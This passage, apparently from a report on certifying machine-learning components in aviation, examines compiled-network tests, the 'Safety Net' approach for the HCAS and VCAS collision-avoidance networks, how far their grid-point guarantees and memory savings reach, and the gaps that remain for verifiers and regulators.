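The team compiled LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, and two simulators reproduced the expected output exactly. This is a successful test of one network rather than the proof of correct compilation that Faure-Gignoux and colleagues claim, because the compiler could still mistranslate another network. Engineers had to connect the five layers by hand, and the tests did not use a physical chip. The main processor still does some of the conversion between layers.

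### A network with a table of its mistakes

A Safety Net combines a network with a lookup table that holds the correct answer for every input the network gets wrong. It requires a reference that gives the correct answer for every input. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built Safety Nets for HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs or descents. Both are open-source systems modelled on early versions of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X.

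The reference is a table of advisories on a grid of possible encounters. HCAS uses 40 networks, each with three inputs and 53,792 grid points, and VCAS uses nine, each with four inputs and 4,053,465 grid points. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, trained the networks on the entire grid and then ran them on every point. They used no separate test set because the networks are meant to memorise the table and have no other inputs to generalise to.

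The HCAS networks agreed with the reference at 99.65% of the points and the VCAS networks at 97.77%. A table of exceptions corrects the rest, so the combined system matches the reference at every grid point. Running the networks on every permitted input proves this, so no verifier was necessary. The proof holds only for the arithmetic used in the check, because different rounding could change the answer at a point that is not in the table.

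Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets several of EASA's learning objectives by construction. For instance, the generalisation gap, which EASA wants applicants to limit, is exactly zero on the grid. But this is their own reading of the objectives, and EASA has not accepted a Safety Net on this basis in the study.

The guarantee has two limits. First, real encounters fall between grid points, and the system rounds them to the nearest one. Neighbouring bearings on the HCAS grid are 9 degrees apart, and the largest distances are 8,000 feet apart. The original tables interpolated between points instead. An earlier Safety Net study used formal verifiers to cover whole regions between the grid points, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. Second, agreement with the reference does not prove that a sequence of advisories prevents a collision. Proving that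 would take a search like Bak and Tran's.

The memory saving is also doubtful. Christensen and colleagues compare the Safety Nets, which take up 4.76 MiB for HCAS and 222.83 MiB for VCAS, with a table-based ACAS X that takes up at least 4 GiB. But HCAS and VCAS are much smaller than ACAS X. HCAS has about 2.15 million grid points in total, and VCAS has about 36.5 million. A plain list with one byte per advisory would need 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets, and would give the same answers at those points. It would also contain no learned component, so ordinary software rules would apply.

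A more compact table of exceptions would shrink the VCAS system to an estimated 20 MiB, which is smaller than the plain list. For HCAS, the networks alone are larger than the list. Compression could be more useful for the full ACAS Xu, where a comparable grid has about 1.2 billion points for each part of the system, but it is unknown how many exceptions a network would leave there.

### Comparing the projects

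| Function | Inputs to one network | Reference answers | Level | Strongest evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise altitude | – | From the algorithm it replaces | D | Evidence agreed with the FAA | Low criticality only |
| Bearing life | Window of condition data | Recorded bearings only | Ground use | Proofs near test points | Inputs between test points |
| Helicopter weight | 350 numbers | Recorded flights only | C (assumed) | Statistical tests, proof against overflow | Large single errors, input monitor |
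| Collision avoidance (Safety Net) | 3 or 4 numbers | For every grid point | Not assigned | Check of every grid point | States between grid points |

The evidence is strongest for networks that imitate an existing function, which are also the ones engineers need least. The cruise-altitude and collision-avoidance networks do this to save computing time or memory, so engineers can compare each network with the original function. The weight estimator does something no existing program does, so engineers can compare it only with recorded flights.

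Even with a perfect reference, the weight estimator could not be checked exhaustively. If each of its 350 inputs could take only two values, there would be more than 10¹⁰⁵ combinations.

Better verifiers would help with some of the gaps. They could prove the weight estimator's stability for all inputs, cover the space between the bearing test points and bound the effect of rounding. They could also extend a Safety Net's guarantee from grid points to the regions between them, as the earlier study did on a small scale.

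A verifier cannot determine whether recorded takeoffs represent future flights, or provide the true weight of a helicopter in the air. Before a verifier can check the size of individual errors, someone has to decide how large an error may be. Translating the network into code that avionics engineers can trace and calculating its worst-case running time are separate tasks.

Regulators' limits on criticality are another obstacle. If regulators gave ACAS X the same criticality level as TCAS II, which it is meant to replace, a Safety Net for ACAS X would fall outside EASA's 2024 guidance even if the evidence for the Safety Net were complete. Research on more critical functions has begun. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) concerns a system at level A, the highest.

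Camera systems are furthest from both of Cofer's starting points. Daedalean and the FAA flight-tested a network that guides small aircraft to a runway. According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, the network recognised runways that were not in its training data as well as those that were. They studied it as a backup for navigation systems such as GPS, where the pilot has another source of position to compare it with.
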